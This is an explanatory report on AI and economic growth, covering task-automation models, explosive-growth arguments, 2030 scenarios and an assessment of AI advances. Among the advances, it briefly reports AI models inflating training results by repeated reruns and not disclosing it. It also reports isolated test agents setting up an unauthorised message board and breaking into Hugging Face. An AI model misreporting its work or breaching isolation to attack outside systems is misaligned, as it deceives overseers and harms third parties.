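*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) treats AI as the latest stage of an automation process at least two hundred years old, which runs from the spinning jenny through steam and electricity to computer chips. In the paper's model, the economy's output requires many tasks, some done by people and the rest by machines, and machines take over more of them over time.

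An earlier model, which Joseph Zeira published in 1998, let producers replace one task with another fairly easily. It predicts that automation speeds up growth. If machines went from doing a third of the work to doing half, growth would rise from 2 percent to about 2.7 percent a year, and the owners of capital would receive half of all income instead of a third. Neither growth nor capital's share rose in this way over the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues therefore assumed that tasks are poor substitutes for one another:

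Y = A × (average of X^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here Y is total output, X is the amount of each task done, and A is the general level of technology. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily producers can replace one task with another. If σ is 0.5 and a task becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to the others, producers use about 5 percent less of it, so its share of their spending rises.

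With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes A divided by the average of 1/X. Suppose A is 1 and an economy has two equally important tasks, growing wheat and baking bread. If X is 1 for both, output is 1. If farmers then grow 100 times as much wheat while baking stays the same, the average of 1/X falls from 1 to 0.505, and output rises to 1.98, slightly less than double. Baking has become a bottleneck task, one that limits total output however much the other tasks improve.

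The same formula shows what happens if machines make some tasks free. Suppose people do every task at first, with X equal to 1. If half the tasks become free, 1/X is zero for those and 1 for the others. The average of 1/X is then 0.5, so output doubles. If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, X rises to 2 there, the average falls to 0.25, and output reaches four times its original level. In each cell of the table, the first number is for workers who stay where they were and the second is for workers who move.

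| Share of tasks that become free | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.3 times / 2.7 times | 2 times / 4 times | 8 times / 16 times |
| Nine tenths | 2.7 times / 27 times | 10 times / 100 times | 1,000 times / 10,000 times |
| All | No limit | No limit | No limit |

At any elasticity below one, only full automation removes the limit on output. But the table also shows that the limit depends heavily on the elasticity, which economists have not measured well. Most estimates are for capital and labour as a whole, not for individual tasks, and they range from about 0.3 to 0.7.

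This model easily produces steady growth. With an elasticity of 0.5 and workers who move to the remaining tasks, halving the share of tasks that people do quadruples output. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows by about 2 percent a year. This can go on indefinitely because each year's 1 percent comes out of a smaller remainder. Aghion and colleagues show that growth can also be steady when machines are costly and people save to buy them. In their example, capital's share of income settles at about a third even as people do fewer and fewer tasks.

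On this account, electricity and computers kept automation going but did not permanently speed it up. The things they made cheap also became a smaller share of total spending, as food did when farming became more productive. Computers' share of American income rose to about 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously.

The model does not explain why growth was 2 percent rather than some other rate. Aghion and colleagues chose a pace of automation that keeps growth steady, and they say economists do not know enough to derive that pace from more basic causes. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo offer another explanation, in which people invent new tasks for themselves as fast as machines take over old ones. In the model, a technology would have to speed up automation to raise the growth rate. If machines took over 5 percent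 of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1 percent, growth would be about 10 percent a year.

### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tried to measure how quickly machines have taken over tasks. No statistical office records this, so they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in past years. By these estimates, the automated share in American private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

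A firm gains almost nothing at first from automating a task, because it switches when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, the United States would have lost at least 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023.

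These figures depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If automation actually proceeded at half the estimated pace, machines' estimated advantage in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the result almost disappears. An elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3 lowers the lost growth to 57 percent.

### Free software and free power

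In the task model, even a spectacular technology can have a small effect on output. Americans spend about 2 percent of GDP on software. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if software became free and unlimited, output would get a one-time gain of only 2 percent, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, became free, output would rise by just under a fifth, assuming an elasticity of 0.3.

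That last figure assumes the displaced workers do nothing else. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and were equally productive there, the same formula would give a gain of 48 percent.

The history of electricity suggests that the software figure may also be too low. Energy was at most about 3 percent of American manufacturers' costs around 1900, so by the same formula even free power would have raised their output by no more than about 3 percent. Yet engineers reported gains of 20 or 30 percent from electric drive. The average gain may have been smaller, but much of it came from rearranging the factory rather than saving power.

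A task's share of costs is a good guide to a technology's value if the technology only makes that task cheaper, but a poor one if it changes how people do their other tasks. If software were free, firms could probably automate work that they now do without it, and the 2 percent figure doesn't account for that.

### Automating research

AI could also raise growth by doing research. Economists often describe research with an idea production function:

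dA/dt = A^φ × S^λ

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how much it improves each year, and S is research effort. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the yearly improvement. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. If φ is positive, existing knowledge makes new discoveries easier, and if φ is negative, discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones.

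Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, A^(φ−1) × S^λ. If φ is below 1, technology's own progress slows its growth, so research effort has to keep rising just to hold growth steady:

λ × growth of research effort = (1 − φ) × growth of technology

Inventors' share of the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, but productivity growth lagged, according to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb concluded in 2020 that ideas are getting harder to find. For example, keeping up Moore's Law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the whole economy, they estimate that 1 − φ is 3.1 when λ is set to 1, so φ is −2.1. Research effort then has to grow by 3.1 percent a year, doubling about every 23 years, to keep total factor productivity growing by 1 percent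 a year. Another explanation for steady growth, then, is that a growing number of researchers roughly offset the growing difficulty of their work.

Now suppose that AI systems do the research, and that research effort grows in step with technology, so that S equals A. The equation becomes:

dA/dt = A^(φ+λ)

The growth rate is then A^(φ+λ−1). If φ + λ is exactly 1, growth is steady. If it is more than 1, growth speeds up without limit as technology improves. This is the equation for hyperbolic growth again, with φ + λ − 1 as the strength of the feedback.

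By Bloom and colleagues' estimate, φ + λ is −1.1, so the condition fails by a wide margin. Each doubling of A would cut the growth rate by more than three quarters. For growth to accelerate, research effort would have to grow more than 3.1 times as fast as technology. But the estimate is an average for the whole economy, and AI research may be easier or harder to speed up than research in general.

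### The case for explosive growth

Tom Davidson argued in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy that advanced AI could cause explosive growth, defined as the world economy growing by more than 30 percent a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023 and found explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but they thought high confidence was unwarranted. Jones and Tonetti cite both among the works that raise this possibility.

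The argument starts from the fact that an economy can't easily produce more people. Higher output once led to more people and so more ideas, but this link ended when richer families stopped having more children. AI could restore it, because an economy with more output can build more computers and run more AI workers on them.

If machines can do every task, including building machines, output depends only on capital and technology, and capital grows by the following rule:

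growth of capital = (share of output invested × output per unit of capital) − depreciation

Better technology raises output per unit of capital, so capital grows faster. More capital also means more output for research, which improves technology further. The increasing difficulty of finding new ideas slows this process but does not stop it. Even with φ at −2.1, each doubling of capital would eventually raise A by about 25 percent. Growth accelerates because the supply of machine researchers grows much faster than technology. Research effort that grew only in step with technology would not be enough to produce this acceleration.

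Even full automation might not make growth explosive right away. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year, and has $2.50 of capital for every dollar of yearly output, so each dollar of capital produces $0.40 a year. If machines did everything but were no more productive than today's capital, growth would be 20 percent × 0.4 − 5 percent, or only 3 percent a year. Growth of 30 percent would require capital to be more than four times as productive, or people to invest nearly 90 percent of output.

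AI hardware might be that productive. A $20,000 server that did $60,000 worth of work a year would produce three dollars a year for every dollar of capital, and an economy of such servers would grow by 55 percent a year while still investing only a fifth of its output. But an economy also needs power stations, factories and houses, which take longer to pay for themselves. No fully automated economy has ever existed, so nobody can measure how productive capital would be in one.

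### What could hold growth back

The argument for explosive growth depends on machines doing every task. If people always had to do 5 percent of tasks, making the other 95 percent free would multiply output by 3.6, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3 and workers who stay in their current tasks. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at their own tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. Their examples of tasks that people may keep doing for decades include rewiring a renovated house, running a kindergarten class and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night.

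Research has bottleneck tasks too. A mathematician may need no laboratory, but a drug company has to wait to see whether patients recover. Suppose that thinking makes up nine tenths of research and AI makes it unlimited, while researchers can run no more experiments than before. If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments is 0.5, effective research effort rises tenfold. If discoveries also get harder at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimate, growth in total factor productivity would jump from 1 to 10 percent a year, then fall back to about 3 percent within ten years. Technology would end up at 2.1 times the level it would otherwise have reached. To keep growth high, AI would have to keep increasing the number of experiments or find ways to do without them. Researchers do not have good estimates of how far better reasoning can replace experiments.

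Demand can also limit growth. Economists weight each product's growth by its share of spending. If people spend a tenth of their income on goods whose output rises by 30 percent a year, and the rest on services that do not grow, measured growth is 3 percent. If the goods then become so cheap that they take up only a twentieth of spending, growth falls to 1.5 percent. People may also prefer human teachers, musicians or athletes even when machines are just as good. Conversable Economist adds that AI cannot create more land or natural resources. Demand limits growth less if people spend their extra income on new products that machines can make.

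Regulation can turn a task that machines could do into a bottleneck. If a law requires a doctor to sign every prescription, doctors' time limits the number of prescriptions, however good the machines are. American rules delayed nuclear power and raised its cost, and governments might restrict AI more tightly if it displaced many workers. But a country that allowed more automation could grow much faster than its rivals, which would press them to follow. The outcome would depend on how many governments held out and for how long, which growth models cannot predict. Even without a ban, adoption can be slow. Jones notes that driverless cars have taken more than twenty years to develop since they raced in a 2005 contest held by DARPA, an American military research agency.

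### Simulations with both feedback and bottlenecks

Jones and Tonetti built a model in which automation leads to more ideas and those ideas lead to more automation, but the tasks left to people hold back output. They ran it with two sets of assumptions.

If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth rises only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always require people.

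The numbers are provisional. The 2040 growth rate in the faster case had risen to 13 percent when Jones presented the work on 1 May 2026, about a month after the March draft. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30 percent by then, because it assumes automation will come sooner than Jones does. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to economists' belief that bottlenecks are a serious constraint.

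Whether growth eventually explodes in the model depends on a number called Φ, which measures the strength of the feedback. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if it is below 1. This applies when people's share of the tasks shrinks towards zero but never quite reaches it. Jones and Tonetti connect Φ to present-day data with an approximation:

Φ ≈ (growth of people's productivity + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of output

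The calculation assumes that people's productivity grows 0.5 percent a year and output grows 3 percent. The automation rate, the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, is 1.7 percent in the historical case and 4 percent in the computer case. The table shows how Φ changes with the automation rate and the elasticity, with everything else held constant.

| Automation rate per year | Elasticity 0.1 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 |
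|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 percent | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 1.7 percent | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.30 |
| 4 percent | 1.65 | 2.07 | 2.83 |

Jones and Tonetti's historical case is almost exactly on the border of explosive growth. An elasticity of 0.5 would move it over the border, and halving ChatGPT's estimate of past automation would move it well below. We therefore can't tell from the past which side the economy is on. The computer case is explosive at all three elasticities, so the dispute there is whether AI will make machines of every kind improve as fast as computers have.

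We cannot tell from the historical record whether the last human tasks will ever disappear. Jones and Tonetti ran three versions of their historical case: one with 3 percent of tasks permanently reserved for people, one with a human share that shrinks towards zero, and one with full automation at a definite date. Growth looks the same in all three for the next 75 years, but it eventually slows in the first version and explodes in the last.

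### Three scenarios for 2030

Forecasts for the coming decade vary just as much. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collected estimates of AI's contribution to annual growth that range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years, while growth reaches 18 percent a year in some of the economist Anton Korinek's scenarios.

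*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts such views into a single model of the American economy. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September 2026. It presents three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In the model, GDP would grow by 2 percent a year without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
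|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of human work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work on which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | None |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
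| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The gain in total factor productivity is roughly labour's share of income multiplied by the first three assumptions. One of those assumptions, the productivity gain, enters as a logarithm, which is 0.45 in the substantial scenario. This gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. GDP rises by more because firms also invest in extra machines.

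The scenarios differ most in how quickly AI use spreads. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of human work, judging by how people use Anthropic's model Claude, and that people used AI for about a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of all work. By 2030 that share rises to 4 percent in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one, which would require a 21-fold increase in three and a half years. By comparison, electric motors took ten years to go from supplying 5 percent of the power in American factories to supplying 25 percent.

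The gain in GDP also depends on the supply of capital. In the extreme scenario, it ranges from 21 to 43 percent, depending on how readily investors pay for new data centres and other equipment. Korinek and colleagues had no direct measurement of this readiness and chose a middle value.

Automated research contributes very little in any scenario. In the extreme one, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. The effect is small because AI enlarges the research budget only in proportion to GDP, physical tasks hold research back, and new ideas take decades to accumulate. The model leaves out the possibility that AI research produces better AI, except through the gains it assumes at the start. Korinek and colleagues therefore think they have probably underestimated the effect of research.

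The 15.4 percent growth in the extreme scenario comes mostly from AI quickly taking over existing office work, not from feedback that would keep growth accelerating. The model limits AI to cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of American workers. Once AI had spread through those jobs, growth would slow unless robots took over physical work or research kept producing new gains. American factories had a similar but smaller boom in the 1920s, but the country's long-run growth rate stayed near 2 percent.

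## Which AI advances come closest to meeting the conditions?

Growth models usually treat AI as one technology that takes over tasks at some overall rate. In practice AI is a group of advances, and a program that drafts letters would change an economy much less than a robot that could wire a house. The historical cases and the models together suggest five conditions for judging them:

1. People in many sectors use the technology.
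2. It keeps improving for a long time while its cost falls.
3. Users can manage the complementary investment it needs.
4. It raises the rate at which people invent other things.
5. It takes over the human tasks that limit total output.

Steam, electricity and computers all met the first three conditions, while nuclear power had few uses and became more expensive in most countries. The last two conditions matter more for radical change. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain acquired a lasting method of invention and escaped the limits of its land. In a modern economy, the equivalent limit is probably the supply of human labor. These conditions come from a few cases with known outcomes, so they are more useful for identifying what an advance lacks than for proving that it will succeed.

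*The impact of artificial intelligence* (Garfinkel, 2023) argues that AI is starting to become a general-purpose technology, and that such technologies usually change society broadly but gradually. It proposes a simpler test for more radical change: AI would be revolutionary, on the scale of farming or industry, if it ultimately replaced human labour in most domains.

"Most" covers a wide range, though. In the task model with an elasticity of 0.5, making half of all tasks free raises output two- to fourfold, and making nine tenths free raises it ten- to a hundredfold. World income per person has risen about thirtyfold since 1800, so replacing nine tenths of human labour could match that rise, but replacing half would fall well short.

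### Two examples from about 2021

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone named advances that might reach each level of their scale, and called these advances "examples rather than predictions". For the transformative level, they chose offline reinforcement learning and language models.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding actions that work. The system normally learns by trial and error, which would be dangerous in a hospital. Offline reinforcement learning uses records of past decisions instead, so a system might learn from old case files how to treat patients. But the system may come to favour actions that appear too rarely in the records to show whether they work. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought new methods might solve this problem and automate decisions in business, healthcare and robotics.

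Language models have proved the more important of the two. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone expected them to let people operate computers in ordinary language. They do, and they also write software and prove theorems. Reinforcement learning has mattered too, but in a different form. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits it with recent gains in coding and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. In those fields, models can learn by attempting problems and do not need records of human decisions.

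For the radical level, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggested systems that together do most economically relevant tasks, or that automate substantial parts of science. They thought such systems might combine a language interface with a powerful "decision-making engine", which fairly describes today's AI agents. They did well, but one good example out of two does not show that anyone can reliably pick the right advance.

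### Assistants for office work and coding

People in nearly every kind of office now use language models, so they meet the condition of wide use. They are also improving quickly. Mertens and Thompson estimate that in mid-2024 models completed about half of the text tasks that take a person three to four hours, and about 65 percent by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will complete 80 to 95 percent of most text tasks by 2029, but only to a minimally sufficient standard.

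Real work also includes finding the relevant information and meeting an employer's standards. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). An article that meets two thirds of the requirements may be much less than two thirds as useful, because someone still has to find and fix what falls short.

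Software firms have already run into this problem. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Both tools made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over to the firms' software output. With agents, reviewers took longer, made more comments and asked for changes to a larger share of the code.

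A hypothetical firm shows why. It has three programmers who write code and one who reviews it, and each new feature takes 60 hours of writing and 20 of reviewing. If each person works 40 hours a week, the firm finishes two features a week. Agents then cut the writing to 15 hours but raise the reviewing to 25. The reviewer can now approve only 1.6 features a week, so output falls. If the firm instead shares all the work among the four programmers, they need 40 hours per feature rather than the original 80, and output doubles to four features a week.

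Factory owners had a similar problem with electric motors, but moving programmers to new duties is much cheaper than putting up a new building. So the complementary investment looks feasible, although people still have to do the checking, which limits output.

### Agents that run long projects

An AI agent is a system that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take.

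In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that the longest time horizon for software tasks rose from about 5 hours to about 12 within two and a half months. The 12-hour estimate had a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

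METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, while judgement lags behind coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

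Weak judgement matters more in long projects, because later work depends on earlier choices. An agent that gets each stage of a five-stage project right half the time will complete the whole project only 3 percent of the time unless someone corrects it along the way. Other AI systems can make some of these corrections. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) describes projects that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, carried out with Claude Fable 5.2. AI critics and fact-checkers found errors and proposed fixes, but Mollick still had to judge whether the result as a whole was too long, repetitive or unappealing.

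### Systems that do research

AI has changed mathematics more than any other field of research. The LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. In *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), Live Science reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

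AI systems did much worse when Epoch AI tested whether they could invent a way to train AI (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI chose a training method that humans had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then gave two models that had never seen the method 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips to find an equally good one. The method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, or 35 percent on a generous reading that ignores how much it slowed training. The method from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not improve performance.

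Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and they disclosed little or nothing about this in their write-ups. Even GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the human method in their training data, did not match it.

One reason for the contrast with mathematics is that a computer can check each step of a formal proof, so agents can try a huge number of approaches and discard the failures. Someone testing a training method must pay for every trial, and luck can make a useless method look good. The efforts also differed in size. If all 10,000 OpenAI agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked for a combined 100 years. Epoch AI's test does not show what a comparable effort would achieve in AI research.

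Choosing what to study and deciding when the evidence is good enough are harder to check than proofs or training scores. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. For each question, the agents had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would submissions to a leading conference.

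The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents drew large conclusions from small or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. They also used less than half their budget. A second run on one of the questions, with a different model and different software, had nearly all the same problems.

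These were only two papers, and the graders, who knew that AI had written the answers, might have preferred their own approach. Newer models may do better. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image-recognition program as fast as possible. Earlier models mostly made small adjustments to the existing record, while Claude Fable introduced new ideas. But the contest has a clear score, so it does not test the judgement that the agents lacked in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

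AI can speed up research that it cannot yet do alone, because much of the work is engineering. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

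Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, and that it mostly reflects tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also cannot check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

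A doubling would be a large effect, but its importance depends on what happens next. If better models speed up research, which then produces still better models, progress could keep accelerating. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that a "naive extrapolation" of this kind would lead to superintelligence within a year. Progress could instead settle at twice its former speed. EconoTimes cites an estimate that an index of AI capability rose by 6.58 points per billion dollars of AI spending in 2024, but only 0.76 points in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that spending probably pays for serving customers, so the figures may exaggerate how much harder progress has become.

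### Research outside mathematics and computing

Most sciences depend on experiments. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science*. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. But they also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and spent a lot of time checking what AI produced.

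If scientists work 50 hours a week, saving seven hours has the same effect as adding about 16 percent more scientists. According to Bloom and colleagues, research effort has to grow by 3.1 percent a year to keep total factor productivity growing by 1 percent a year. The time saved would equal about five years of that growth in research effort. This would be a useful one-time gain, but a new method of invention would have to raise the rate of discovery for much longer.

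Scientists still use AI mainly for desk work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, examined more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. After about a third of their requests, scientists asked the model to clarify, check or revise its answer.

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions with Claude and presents scenarios for faster research. According to the results reported in EconoTimes, if AI did all the work that requires no physical activity, research output could rise by up to 15 times in computer science and statistics, but only three or four times in chemistry and biology.

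A simple calculation gives similar numbers. Suppose every project needs the same mix of tasks and researchers spend all their time on whatever AI cannot do. If physical work takes a fifteenth of their time today, they can complete 15 times as many projects. If it takes a quarter to a third, they can complete only three to four times as many.

### General-purpose robots

Robots that could run laboratory equipment would remove much of this limit. If they could also cook, build and care for patients, they could do most of the work that software can't. The scenarios by Korinek and colleagues cover only cognitive occupations, which leaves out 38 percent of American workers.

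There is much less evidence for general-purpose robots than for the other advances. Robots have welded cars since the 1960s, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but each does one kind of job in a setting people have prepared or mapped. Language models could learn from the vast amount of text people had already written. No similar record exists of how people move and how hard they press or pull, so robot makers have to collect much of that data themselves.

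Robots would also take longer to multiply than software. The world's car industry makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year. If half of the world's 3.5 billion workers do mainly physical jobs, a robot industry that made as many units a year would need almost 20 years to build one robot for each of them, or six to seven years if each robot could cover three shifts. Robots that helped build other robots could shorten this, but the first ones would have to come from ordinary factories.

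### When many agents work together

The Navier–Stokes result came from thousands of agents, so AI's effect may depend partly on how well agents work together. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) examines this with a model that separates how well workers, human or AI, do particular tasks (competence) from how well they combine their work (coordination).

In the model, competence is a type of average that penalises low scores on individual tests. Suppose a firm needs both coding and writing. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of only 1.8, as does a writer with the reverse scores. Working together, they average 5 on both skills and have a competence of 5. A team of specialists can therefore outperform an AI system that beats each of them individually.

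In the paper's worked example, coordination determines how output changes as a firm grows:

output per worker = competence × e^(1.75 × m ÷ (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

Here m is the number of workers and c is their average coordination score. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which soon levels off. The last term is the loss from working with more colleagues. If c is below 1, this loss eventually outweighs the gain, and the best size for the firm is 1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1. The next table applies these formulas to a firm with a competence of 5.

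| Coordination score | Best number of workers | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (human coders and writers) | 6 | 13.8 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 22.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 27.1 |
| 1.05 | No limit | 40.6 with 1,000 workers, 57.4 with 1 million |

Doubling competence would double every figure in the last column without changing the best firm size. Once coordination passes 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, so a single AI firm could take over a large enough market. But crossing this threshold changes firm size more abruptly than productivity. At a coordination score of 1.05, growing from a thousand workers to a million raises output per worker by only 41 percent.

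Imas and colleagues think AI might eventually pass this threshold because copies of one model can share all their work and have no careers to protect. At present, agents coordinate poorly. In tests the paper cites, systems of several agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, and adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning by 39 to 70 percent. Noam Brown of OpenAI attributes less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents, so the mathematical results are mainly evidence of competence.

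During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents set up an unauthorised message board, and 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Imas and colleagues cite this as a breakdown, because the agents shared false beliefs about how the test worked and did not simply do their tasks. But the incident also shows that agents can organise on a large scale, even if not for the purpose their developers intended.

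People can also lose jobs in two ways in the model. In one simulation, AI becomes more competent and gradually replaces the specialists in a mixed firm. In the other, AI coordination improves until firms made up only of AI become cheaper than human ones, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once. This sudden loss happens at a coordination score of about 0.85, before AI reaches the threshold of 1.

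Wages could fall before either of these things happens. In the model, specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 when AI only matches the average person, even though everyone keeps a job. Imas therefore expects AI to affect wages before employment. Imas and colleagues chose the assumptions behind all these numbers for illustration, and present the results as scenarios, not forecasts.

### Advances that matter mainly in one domain

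An advance can permanently change one field without meeting most of the five conditions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone gave surveillance and swarms of armed drones as examples, and thought both could have such effects without further technical progress. Cybersecurity is now another strong candidate for this kind of change.

Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, performs about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. Once people have copies of such a model, no company or government can take them all back, so the change would be practically irreversible, much like the spread of knowledge about how to build nuclear weapons. The model may be harder to contain than nuclear weapons, because a bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can look for, while a model needs only computers.

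Attackers may not always have the advantage, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first. Every sector relies on computers, so serious attacks could do damage across the economy. But better attack and defence would not by themselves raise the rate of invention or take over most human work.

### The advances compared

Systems that do research come closest to the conditions for radical change, because AI has already sped up discovery across one field, mathematics. But mathematics suits AI unusually well because it needs no laboratory and computers can check formal proofs. In the table, "unknown" includes anything that may be possible but nobody has demonstrated.

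| Advance | Wide use | Improvement and falling cost | Feasible complementary investment | Faster invention | Takes over tasks that limit output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants for office work and coding | Shown | Improvement shown, falling cost partly shown | Partly shown | Partly shown, by saving researchers' time | Unknown, since people still check the work |
| Agents that run long projects | Partly shown, mainly in software | Improvement shown, falling cost unknown | Unknown | Partly shown, in AI engineering | Unknown, since judgement lags |
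| Systems that do research | Partly shown | Improvement shown, falling cost unknown | Unknown where research needs laboratories | Shown in mathematics, partly shown in AI research | Partly shown in mathematics, unknown elsewhere |
| General-purpose robots | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cybersecurity capabilities | Shown only within one domain | Partly shown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

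## Is AI spreading and paying off faster than earlier technologies?

How AI compares with earlier technologies depends on whether one measures users, hours of use or results. By the spring of 2026, three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, about 62 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Neither the personal computer nor the internet spread as fast. But workers used AI for only about 6 percent of their working hours, and most firms said it had not changed their productivity or the number of people they employed.

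### How long earlier technologies took to arrive

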